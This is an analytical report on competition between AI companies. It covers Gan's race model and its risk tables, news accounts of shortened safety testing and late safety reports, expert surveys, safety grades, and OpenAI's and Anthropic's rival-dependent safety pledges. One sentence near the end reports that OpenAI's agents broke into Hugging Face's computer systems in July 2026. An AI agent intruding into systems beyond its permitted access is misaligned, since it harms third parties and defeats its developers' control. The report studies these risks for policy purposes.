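Gan's main scenario has three companies, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. With this κ, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 2.5. Under a common rule, the companies accept another month of delay if it removes at least 0.25 percent. A racing company accepts it only if it removes at least 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent, which is 33 times as much.

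The two conditions differ for two reasons. A racing company ignores the danger its speed adds for its rivals, which turns r into Nr. It also counts the prize it might take from them as a gain, although the industry gains nothing when the prize changes hands. This second effect resembles Loury's account of wasteful races for a discovery, except that haste here adds danger as well as cost.

| Gan's scenario | Research share of computing power | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
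|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 11.8% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Under the common rule, companies almost stop capability research. They cut its share to less than an eight-hundredth of what it is when they race, but the takeoff takes less than four times as long, because Gan assumed that computing power doubles every six months whatever they do. After 69 months, they would have nearly 3,000 times as much computing power as at the start. Companies might buy fewer chips if they could hardly use them to train better models. The last row, which limits the delay to a year, is closer to the slowdowns people propose, and the risk falls much less there.

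Gan's common rule would also maximize the companies' combined profit. It leaves out customers' gains from better AI and harm to anyone else, so it isn't a calculation of what is best for society. The discount rate of 0.25 percent a month is only about 3 percent a year. If investors wanted 12 percent a year, the companies would agree to a further month of delay only while it removed at least 1 percent.

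### Inputs and findings

The 18 months and the 75 percent in the first row are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for slowing AI development. He also assumed that racing companies spend half of their computing power on research, and chose κ to make them do so. The model can therefore estimate how much difference a common rule would make if the scenario were right, but not how dangerous the race is or how fast companies will go.

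Gan recalculated the results with other assumptions:

| What changes | Chance of catastrophe, racing | Chance of catastrophe, common rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 5.8% |
| A takeoff at full speed carries a 25% chance | 25% | 3.8% |
| A full-speed takeoff lasts 9 months | 77% | 9.8% |
| A full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months | 66% | 3.8% |
| The prize is a quarter of the companies' value, not half | 49% | 5.8% |
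| Safety research is a quarter less productive | 89% | 7.4% |
| Safety research is twice as productive | 44% | 3.5% |

A common rule is much safer than racing in every row, but the size of the benefit depends on the assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance is 25 percent, the rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69, and a racing company demands about seven times as much from a month of delay as is required under the common rule, instead of 33 times.

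Gan's claim that rivalry for the prize causes most of the danger is less secure. In the main scenario, removing the rivalry closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. But if companies already count all the danger their own speed adds, removing the rivalry closes only the last 39 percent. The two causes multiply each other, so rivalry's share of the gap depends on which cause is removed first. Averaged over both orders, rivalry accounts for 65 percent of the gap in the main scenario and 44 percent when the full-speed risk is 25 percent.

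If a full-speed takeoff carries less than about a 12 percent chance of catastrophe, no value of κ makes companies settle on a research share of 50 percent, because the wish for earlier profits alone would push them beyond it. Median estimates of the danger in surveys of AI researchers are near this level, between 5 and 10 percent, according to Gan. He argued that estimates for a fast takeoff should be higher than general ones, which is reasonable but doesn't show how much higher.

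The result depends most on the assumption that time makes AI safer. If safety researchers learned nothing from the extra months, V would be negative, because delay would only lengthen exposure to dangerous models. Companies would then not slow down, whether they were racing or under a common rule. Bostrom's argument about timing also depended on whether extra time makes AI safer.

### How many companies

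In Gan's main calculation, adding companies makes each of them race harder. With two companies, each requires a 5 percent benefit before it will delay by a month, and they put 11 percent of their computing power into research. The chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four companies, each requires a 10.6 percent benefit, they put as much computing power as they can into research, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81 percent.

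This calculation holds the industry's total danger fixed for a given research share, so a fourth company doesn't add danger merely by existing. Gan also tried assuming that every company adds the same amount of danger. An extra competitor can then make each company slow down a little, because each is less likely to win the prize. The total risk still rose with each company he added, up to five.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also concluded that a more fragmented industry is more dangerous. In their model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed, so artificial general intelligence arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. In Gan's model, additional companies bring their own computing power, so the two models support the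 same conclusion for different kinds of industry growth.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also found that once the number of companies passes a critical level, companies race even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

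An invented example shows why this is rational. Suppose a safe AI is worth 100 to the company that builds it and nothing to its rivals, every company loses 200 in a catastrophe, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Building the AI is then worth −50 on average, and having a rival build it is worth −100. Every company would prefer that nobody built it, but would rather build it than let a rival do so. Bueno de Mesquita suggested that companies may support industry-wide rules for this reason, even if they have no public spirit. So the head of a company who warns about AI while building it may be sincere.

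Giving each company more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner, but in a market with few companies it can also make them safer, because they spend some of the extra on safety. Above the critical number of companies, more resources increase the danger. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in a concentrated industry. Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, and the three economists also see merit in a public AI project that puts safety before speed. But nobody knows the critical number for the real industry, or whether the industry is above or below it.

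Competition can also make companies too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models a company that may deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage, or hold back to learn from its rivals' experiments. Deploying too early is more likely when companies' technologies are similar. The conclusion that more rivals mean more haste therefore depends on the value of being first, which both Gan and Bueno de Mesquita et al. assumed to be high.

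### One company slowing down alone

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors think that if one company credibly commits to moving more cautiously and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

In Gan's model, one company's slowdown only sometimes leads its rivals to slow down too. The slowdown makes the rivals more likely to win the prize. If most of a rival's value depends on the prize, it then has less reason to hurry. If the prize is small compared with what the rival has anyway, the contest among those still racing becomes closer, and the rival speeds up. For rivals to respond to a small slowdown by slowing too, the prize must be worth more than three times what each company has without it if there are three companies, and more than eight times if there are four.

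Gan also calculated what happens when one of three racing companies cuts back sharply:

| Research share of the restrained company | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three were bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Even a company that almost stops its research achieves only 27 percent of the risk reduction that a common rule would. The risk of a catastrophe falls by 18 points, from 75 to 57 percent, mostly because of the company's own models. If its rivals didn't respond, the risk would still fall to about 61 percent, so their reaction accounts for only about 4 of those points. The restrained company also gives up much of its chance at the prize, which makes it hard to keep investors and staff. But the 18-point fall would still be an enormous benefit to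 everyone else.

In Gan's model, a voluntary promise by all three companies to stay slow wouldn't last. At the slow pace of the common rule, a month of delay removes only 0.25 percent of the hazard. It would have to remove 8.3 percent for each company to stay slow by choice, so each would gain by speeding up again.

### Publishing every discovery

Gan found that one way to slow the companies without imposing a speed limit is to have them all publish their discoveries about capabilities immediately. They would then all work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead and win the prize by moving faster. Each company would also bear the full danger of its own research, because its discoveries would make every company's models more capable, including its own.

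With N companies, research by one company would bring the shared frontier forward by 1/N as much as the same research by all of them. For each month the whole industry would save, one company would add V/N of danger and gain r/N. The N cancels, leaving V ≥ r, the same condition as under a common rule. In the main scenario, average research falls to 0.06 percent.

Companies that release models for anyone to download are still far from publishing everything immediately. Gan noted that delaying a release gives a company a head start, that companies can keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. Companies would also have to trust each other not to hide a discovery just when it became most valuable.

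The model leaves out two further problems. Gan counted only the danger that AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend. If the worst danger came from criminals or hostile states, publishing every discovery could increase it. Gan also assumed that publishing costs companies nothing and that their computing power keeps growing regardless, but a company that can't get ahead may not want to pay for research. Someone who wants AI to advance quickly would count this as a serious loss, since the chance to get ahead is what attracts investors.

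### What safety audits would do to the race

Gan applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. He concluded that the accord won't slow the race. It doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so each still gains as much from speeding up as before. Making the accord law wouldn't change this, since companies would still choose their own speed.

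It could still make the race less dangerous. If audits led every company to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. It would fall further if the companies didn't respond by racing harder. When safety improves, a month of delay removes less danger, so the companies put all their remaining computing power into research and leave nothing for customers. Leaving nothing for customers is unrealistic, and happens in the model because Gan left customer revenue out of the companies' aims.

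Something similar happens if audits make safety research more productive. A 25 percent improvement would lower the risk to 63 percent if companies kept their old pace, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent. Across all the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the benefit. Most of the benefit therefore remains, which is a point in favour of the accord. Gan didn't model how well the audits would work.

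### Why the two models disagree

In both models, a catastrophe would hit every company, but each company considers only its own losses, and that isn't enough to guarantee a safe pace. The models differ in what happens when one company slows down alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the leader, so the leader can protect everyone for a while by slowing down, but a follower that slows down doesn't reduce the danger. In Gan's model, every company's AI models add to the danger, so any company can reduce it a little by slowing down, but no company can reduce it enough alone.

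The two models also differ on the effect of greater danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high enough hazard ends permanent racing, while in Gan's model the companies race despite a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The difference arises partly because Gan assumed that racing is this dangerous and then set κ, which measures how much arriving early matters, so that the companies would race anyway.

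The larger disagreement is about whether promises can hold. In Gan's model, companies choose their research shares once, so none can punish another for breaking its word. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can start racing as soon as a rival does, and that threat sustains an agreement. Gan acknowledged that his results could change if companies could watch each other's progress and respond. If they could do so quickly enough, verified promises might partly replace a law, at least while the danger to the companies' own profits was large.

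Gan's scenario suggests how quickly they would have to respond. Because AI speeds up AI research, companies working at full speed take about 15 of the 18 months to get halfway through the takeoff and only about three to finish it. The second half carries three quarters of the danger. A company that hid its models for those last three months could finish the takeoff before its rivals learned it had broken the agreement.

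## Product launches and safety testing under competition, 2022–2025

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, journalists have reported several occasions when an AI company tested a product for less time than before, or launched it over the objections of its own staff. Rivals were close behind each time, but the company might have rushed even without them. Its managers may have believed the product was safe, wanted to save money or planned badly, all of which could also happen at a monopoly. Competition is a more likely cause when a company changed course soon after a rival's move, or when its own managers gave the rival as their reason.

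### Chatbots after ChatGPT

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but decided that releasing it was too risky. Then ChatGPT came out and soon had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Google declared a "code red" and proposed a "green lane" to shorten its process for assessing and reducing potential harms, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). According to an internal presentation reviewed by the New York Times, Google also planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI.

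*In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, the newspaper's April 2023 report, available from Communications Today, describes what happened next. It draws on internal documents and 15 current and former employees of Google and Microsoft. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told research and safety executives that the chief executive was pushing hard for a release and that they should fast-track AI projects. Some replied that they would maintain safety standards. In March two employees who reviewed AI products recommended blocking Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT, because they thought it wasn't ready. Two people familiar with the process said the reviewers' director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Google released Bard to some users on 21 March.

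Gennai replied that Bard was an experiment, so the reviewers weren't supposed to give an opinion on whether it went ahead. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. Google said it had kept the launch small because of these debates. Fortune (2023) reported that, before the launch, a spokesperson had said Google was testing its AI to make sure it was "helpful and safe".

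Google's change of mind is the best evidence from this period that a rival made a company less careful. Google held back Meena in 2020, then released Bard over its reviewers' objections once ChatGPT had millions of users. Its managers may have thought Bard was safer than Meena, but that wouldn't explain a plan to accept more risk. A better objection is that Google learned from ChatGPT's success that people wanted chatbots even if the answers were sometimes wrong. A monopolist that learned this might also have released one, though this explains Google's decision to launch Bard better than its hurry to do so.

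Microsoft made many of its decisions before ChatGPT's release, so they are harder to blame on it. In 2022 ethicists and other employees warned that a planned chatbot could spread disinformation and degrade critical thinking. That summer Satya Nadella, the chief executive, decided the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it. In October, a month before ChatGPT's release, Microsoft moved most members of one of its largest technology ethics teams to other groups. It launched the Bing chatbot in February 2023 and laid off the rest of the team in March. Bove (2023) reported in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* that Amazon cut its team too, so the cuts may have been partly to save money.

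In an internal email in March, Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry now about things Microsoft could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, and that the difference is sometimes a matter of weeks. He wrote this after the Bing launch in February, so the email is evidence of how at least one executive thought, but not of why Microsoft went ahead with the launch.

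The prediction also turned out badly for Microsoft, an example of how managers can misjudge the value of launching first. Bing's chatbot came out about six weeks before Bard, but Google, not Microsoft, now competes with OpenAI and Anthropic for the technical lead.

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, replied that experts from across the company had worked on Bing and that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. Both companies said they had limited the first release and built filters against harmful content.

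The employees were mostly concerned about false answers, online harassment and users becoming too attached to a chatbot. A company can correct or withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own computers, as Microsoft did with its earlier chatbot Tay after users prompted it to write racist messages. Thierer's trial and error works fairly well for harms like these but much less well for biological weapons, and by 2024 OpenAI was testing its models for dangers of that kind.

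### Less time for tests

In 2023, OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously. It also adopted the Preparedness Framework, a set of safety rules for catastrophic risks. Its first major opportunity to apply them was GPT-4o, which it launched in May 2024. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and that testers had compressed the framework's evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees. It also reported that the company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

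OpenAI said that it "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. A representative of its preparedness team said that a week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted that this was "not the best way to do it". In April, he and the company's leaders had agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of the model that the team had already tested.

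The plan answers part of the criticism, because OpenAI had fixed the launch date but not which version to release. But the plan could work only if a week was long enough to notice a problem. The advisory group that was supposed to study the results also had little time.

Other testing lasted much longer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside testers had access to versions of the model from early March to late June. But some of that testing took place after the launch, and OpenAI didn't publish the system card until 8 August.

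Nobody quoted in the Washington Post article blamed the launch date on a particular competitor. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Pressure to sell products can come from investors and customers as well as rivals. Poor planning is another possible explanation, and OpenAI promised to allow more time for testing in future. If planning had been the only problem, testers should have had more time with later models.

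In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources for safety tests, in an article that Goldbach (2025) copied in *Need Longer AI Testing Time*. Testers had six months with GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in 2023, and one said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI planned to give some testers less than a week with o3, a model designed for complex reasoning. METR, an outside evaluator, said that it had "relatively little time" with o3, according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*.

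OpenAI had also committed to building customised versions of its models to test how dangerous they could become if misused, for example whether they could help make a virus spread more easily. It had done this only in a limited way, with an older, less capable model.

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations faster and that it tested models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. It also said there was no agreed method for testing customised versions. Automation could well explain part of the cut in testing time, since a program can run thousands of known tests in a few hours. It helps less with dangers nobody has thought to test for, which may include those that testers took two months to find in GPT-4.

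This time, people familiar with the matter named "competitive pressures" as the cause. That makes the evidence stronger than for GPT-4o, though the sources were anonymous and may not have known why managers chose the date. One o3 tester gave a slightly different reason, saying OpenAI wanted to release the model faster because there was more demand for it. High demand would tempt a monopolist to hurry too, but a monopolist could probably wait a month without losing its customers. Cost, rather than competition, could explain the missing customised tests, which require outside experts, special data and a lot of computing power. Skipping them would have saved OpenAI money whether or not it had competitors.

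### Late safety reports

When a company releases an important model, it usually publishes a report, called a model card or system card, on how it tested the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without one, although it described the model as its most capable yet. The company had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish such reports for all major public models more powerful than the existing ones, and made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in 2024 (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

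Google said that it had tested the model before release and that a report was coming. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported that Google published a short model card on 16 April, three weeks after the release, and that an expert on AI governance called it "meager". Google explained in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that it publishes a full technical report once per family of models, after making the family generally available. The March version was a preview by that standard, but the public was already using it. British lawmakers later accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

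Other companies had similar lapses. OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing a safety report on it. xAI released Grok 4 in 2025 without a timely safety report.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, told Nolan and Kahn that these companies were releasing models too quickly in a "competitive rush to dominate the field". He was judging from outside the companies, and the evidence for his explanation is weaker here than in the earlier cases. A late report doesn't show that a company skipped any tests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also faced the same pressure but had published reports alongside their models, according to Transformer's *Google breaks its promises*.

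By April 2025 the Trump administration had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI and signalled that it would regulate lightly. A company that no longer expected strict federal regulation had less reason to finish its safety report on time, even if it had no rivals.

### Launches that companies delayed

Companies have also held products back. Google kept Meena from the public, and OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019. Both decisions came before the chatbot race, so they are weak evidence that companies stay careful under competition. If anything, they support the idea that companies can be more careful when no rival is about to overtake them.

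Some later cases are better evidence of restraint. OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-4o while competing with other AI companies. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its most powerful model, Mythos, only to a small group of trusted organisations because it could expose security flaws to criminals, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. However, a company that holds back its riskiest release can still rush others.

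Companies now also publish more about their testing. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results, though OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions from them. The reports of rushed testing could still be accurate, because a company that automates its tests can run and publish more of them while giving people less time to look for surprises. Outsiders can't tell whether such a company has become more careful overall without knowing what its testers would have found with more time.

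### What specialists expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), reports how 272 specialists from 37 countries rated 24 risks from AI, including competition. It is a Delphi study, in which participants answer the same questions over several rounds and can change their answers after seeing the others' anonymous ratings and reasons. The rounds ran from September to November 2025.

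The study defined "competitive dynamics" as a race between AI developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. That threshold is much lower than human extinction, the outcome in Jones's and Bostrom's calculations.

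| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | The same with practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |

Competition is therefore tied for the highest average severity, though the experts gave several other risks a higher chance of catastrophe. The margin of error on the 16.6 percent estimate is 12.0 to 21.6 percent. When the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, competition was not among the five most common answers.

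The last column shows the experts' estimates if governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. These efforts cut the estimated danger from competition by more than half, a larger proportion than for any of the other three risks in the table. The experts may think it is easier to slow a race than to contain a dangerous capability. But the study didn't specify what the efforts would be, so one expert may have imagined a binding treaty and another a few new standards.

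Saeri and colleagues also pointed out that their participants were specialists in AI risk, not trained forecasters. People who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than their peers, and each participant rated severity only for risks in their own field. In earlier research, subject experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasts did.

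The ratings are also not independent of the theories in earlier sections. Saeri and colleagues cite both the 2013 race model and Askell and colleagues' paper to explain why developers might take too little care. The Anh Han, who helped design the race game that people and language models later played, is one of the study's many contributing authors. The specialists may be right to take these arguments seriously, but their agreement adds little to the evidence that competition has made companies less careful.

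### Grades for the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, grades companies on their safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) explains that the group publishes the grades partly to offset competitive pressure, hoping that companies will want to look better than their rivals. Seven outside experts judged nine companies for the July 2026 edition, using public information and the companies' answers to a survey.

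The 2024 grades below come from the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The 2026 scores come from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) and, for xAI, from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.

| Company | 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C (2.28) |
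| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C (2.01) |
| xAI | D+ or lower | F (0.65) |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division improved their grades while competition between them grew fiercer, which is hard to reconcile with a simple race to the bottom. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, despite the complaints about o3, because of its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. But disclosure may explain part of the rise, since reviewers can give credit only for work that a company reveals, and five companies took part in the institute's survey for the first time in late 2025 (Cumming, 2025). eWeek cautions that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs.

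The gap between Anthropic and xAI shows that companies in the same market still have some choice about how careful to be. It also suggests that Grok 4's missing report may have had more to do with xAI's priorities than with the timing of one launch. xAI didn't answer the 2026 survey and fell from fourth place to seventh, so the threat of a bad grade seems to have had little effect on it. Mistral, the French company that came last, told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit companies whose models anyone can download.

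All nine companies failed on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

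## Safety pledges that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written down how they will respond if a rival is more careful or less careful than they are. In these documents the companies give their own reasons, which most reports of rushed launches don't include. The companies can also change the wording, and Anthropic has changed its main promise.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

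In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was concerned about late-stage work on artificial general intelligence "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to succeeding first. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical condition for assisting might be that the project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

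In the 2013 race model, this promise counts as low enmity, because a company willing to help a careful rival win has less to lose by coming second. In a later essay, OpenAI listed the promise and a cap on investors' returns among the ways it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

But the promise applies only when a rival is ahead, and OpenAI decides whether that rival is careful enough. If three companies are level, none has to stop, even though a close race leaves them the least time for precautions. The Charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, on the grounds that safety advocacy alone wouldn't give it enough influence, so the company has to compete hard until the promise applies.

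In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). By that standard, OpenAI could argue that no rival yet deserves its help. The blogger caput, in *Their principles*, noted that a newer OpenAI statement mentions artificial general intelligence only twice, compared with 12 times in the Charter. This difference doesn't mean OpenAI has withdrawn its promise to help, and the Charter was still on its website in June 2026.

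### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy is a safety framework, meaning a company's published rules on the safeguards it requires at each level of model capability. Anthropic said the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, the company called this a commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment, and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

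Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company tested its models for dangerous abilities, such as giving people with basic technical training significant help in making biological or nuclear weapons. If it couldn't show that a model was well short of this threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it and add stronger protection against misuse and theft, whatever its rivals were doing.

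Anthropic could revise the policy containing this promise, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones. It also hadn't finished writing the safeguards for more dangerous models. In 2023 it said these might depend on unsolved research problems, so applying the rule honestly could have meant a very long pause.

### OpenAI's permission to adjust

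In its April 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this clause.

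There is a reasonable argument for making safety pledges depend on what rivals do. If a rival already sells a model that will help a criminal make a weapon, OpenAI's refusal to help protects few people, because the criminal will use the rival's model. Loosening OpenAI's safeguards would then add little to the danger.

The argument is much weaker for accidents. If two companies each run an independent 2 percent risk of losing control of an AI, the chance that at least one loses control is almost 4 percent. One company's carelessness therefore doesn't reduce the other's reason to be careful. OpenAI would have to separate these two kinds of danger to properly apply its condition about overall risk.

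### What Anthropic promises now

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with promises that depend on its competitors. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI blog post by Williams and Freund, called this the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now lists separately what it will do on its own and what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit" to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

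Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported. This is unusually direct evidence of a race dynamic, because the company cited competition when explaining why it weakened a safety rule. Anthropic admitted that the situation it feared hadn't happened yet, so it was responding to what it expected rivals to do.

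Anthropic changed its policy partly because of competition and partly because it had found that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid. It now prefers to ask for a convincing argument that a model is safe. A company with no rivals might have made that change too, but it wouldn't have needed to make its promise to pause depend on what other companies do.

Semafor also reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped commitments to pause, according to the AI Safety Index.

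Anthropic's new policy makes three promises about competitors:

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
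| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could add it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A "highly capable" model was originally one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. So the promises to delay apply only to models that could greatly speed up AI research.

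Even then, Anthropic's lead will rarely require it to delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei has said the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. With gaps that small, it would be hard to find clear evidence that no competitor will catch up soon. Any delay would also end once Anthropic lost its lead.

The promise to match careful competitors is just as narrow, because one careless or secretive competitor cancels it. If each of five competitors had an independent 80 percent chance of providing strong evidence of its care, the chance that all five would do so would be 33 percent. The promise also doesn't apply if no company can argue convincingly that its models are safe. Anthropic therefore has no firm duty to delay in a close race between careless companies, which is where a pause would be most useful.

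Other parts of the new policy don't depend on rivals. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also sets itself public safety goals, though it says these aren't hard commitments. One was to build an internal system that finds ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished the system in October, almost three months early. Anthropic evidently takes the goals seriously, but this one didn't require it to develop AI more slowly.

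Anthropic has since moved slightly back towards its old position. In April 2026 it added that it might pause even when none of the promises in the table required it to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, says the company would "strongly consider pausing" in such cases. This is much weaker than a promise to pause, and Anthropic described the April changes as mostly clarifications.

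The July version also narrowed the definition of "highly capable". If AI greatly speeds up research but something else keeps overall progress steady, Anthropic won't count that speed-up as crossing the threshold. It would then have no duty to delay, unless its models could also replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost.

### Revisions since August 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The next month OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI said the break-in wasn't the only reason for its stricter safety measures.

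In November, OpenAI described some of its new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI thinks it should train frontier models without live internet access. It also requires stronger evidence during training that a model behaves as intended, and safety cases, or structured arguments that a model is safe enough. It acknowledged that these requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

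OpenAI also has a separate document showing how it meets legal requirements, but it still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It therefore matters whether the rewrite keeps the adjustment clause. OpenAI could, for example, limit the clause to misuse and require an outside evaluator to confirm that a rival's safeguards are weaker.

Anthropic wrote in October that policies against releasing dangerous models might also need to address how quickly companies develop AI. It plans to publish a policy framework on this by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Mathur reported that in November the company raised the standards it must meet before training its next frontier model and postponed the training, although no safety incident had prompted the decision.

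Both companies have therefore gone further than their promises about rivals required, so a weak promise doesn't mean a company will do only the minimum. But a company that slows down voluntarily can later decide to speed up again.

### Should a pledge depend on rivals?

Anthropic defends conditional pledges by arguing that a careful company has to stay near the front to have any influence. Amodei makes the same case when he describes a "race to the top," claiming that a careful company can lead rivals to copy its practices by winning customers and staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that this works better for the leader, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

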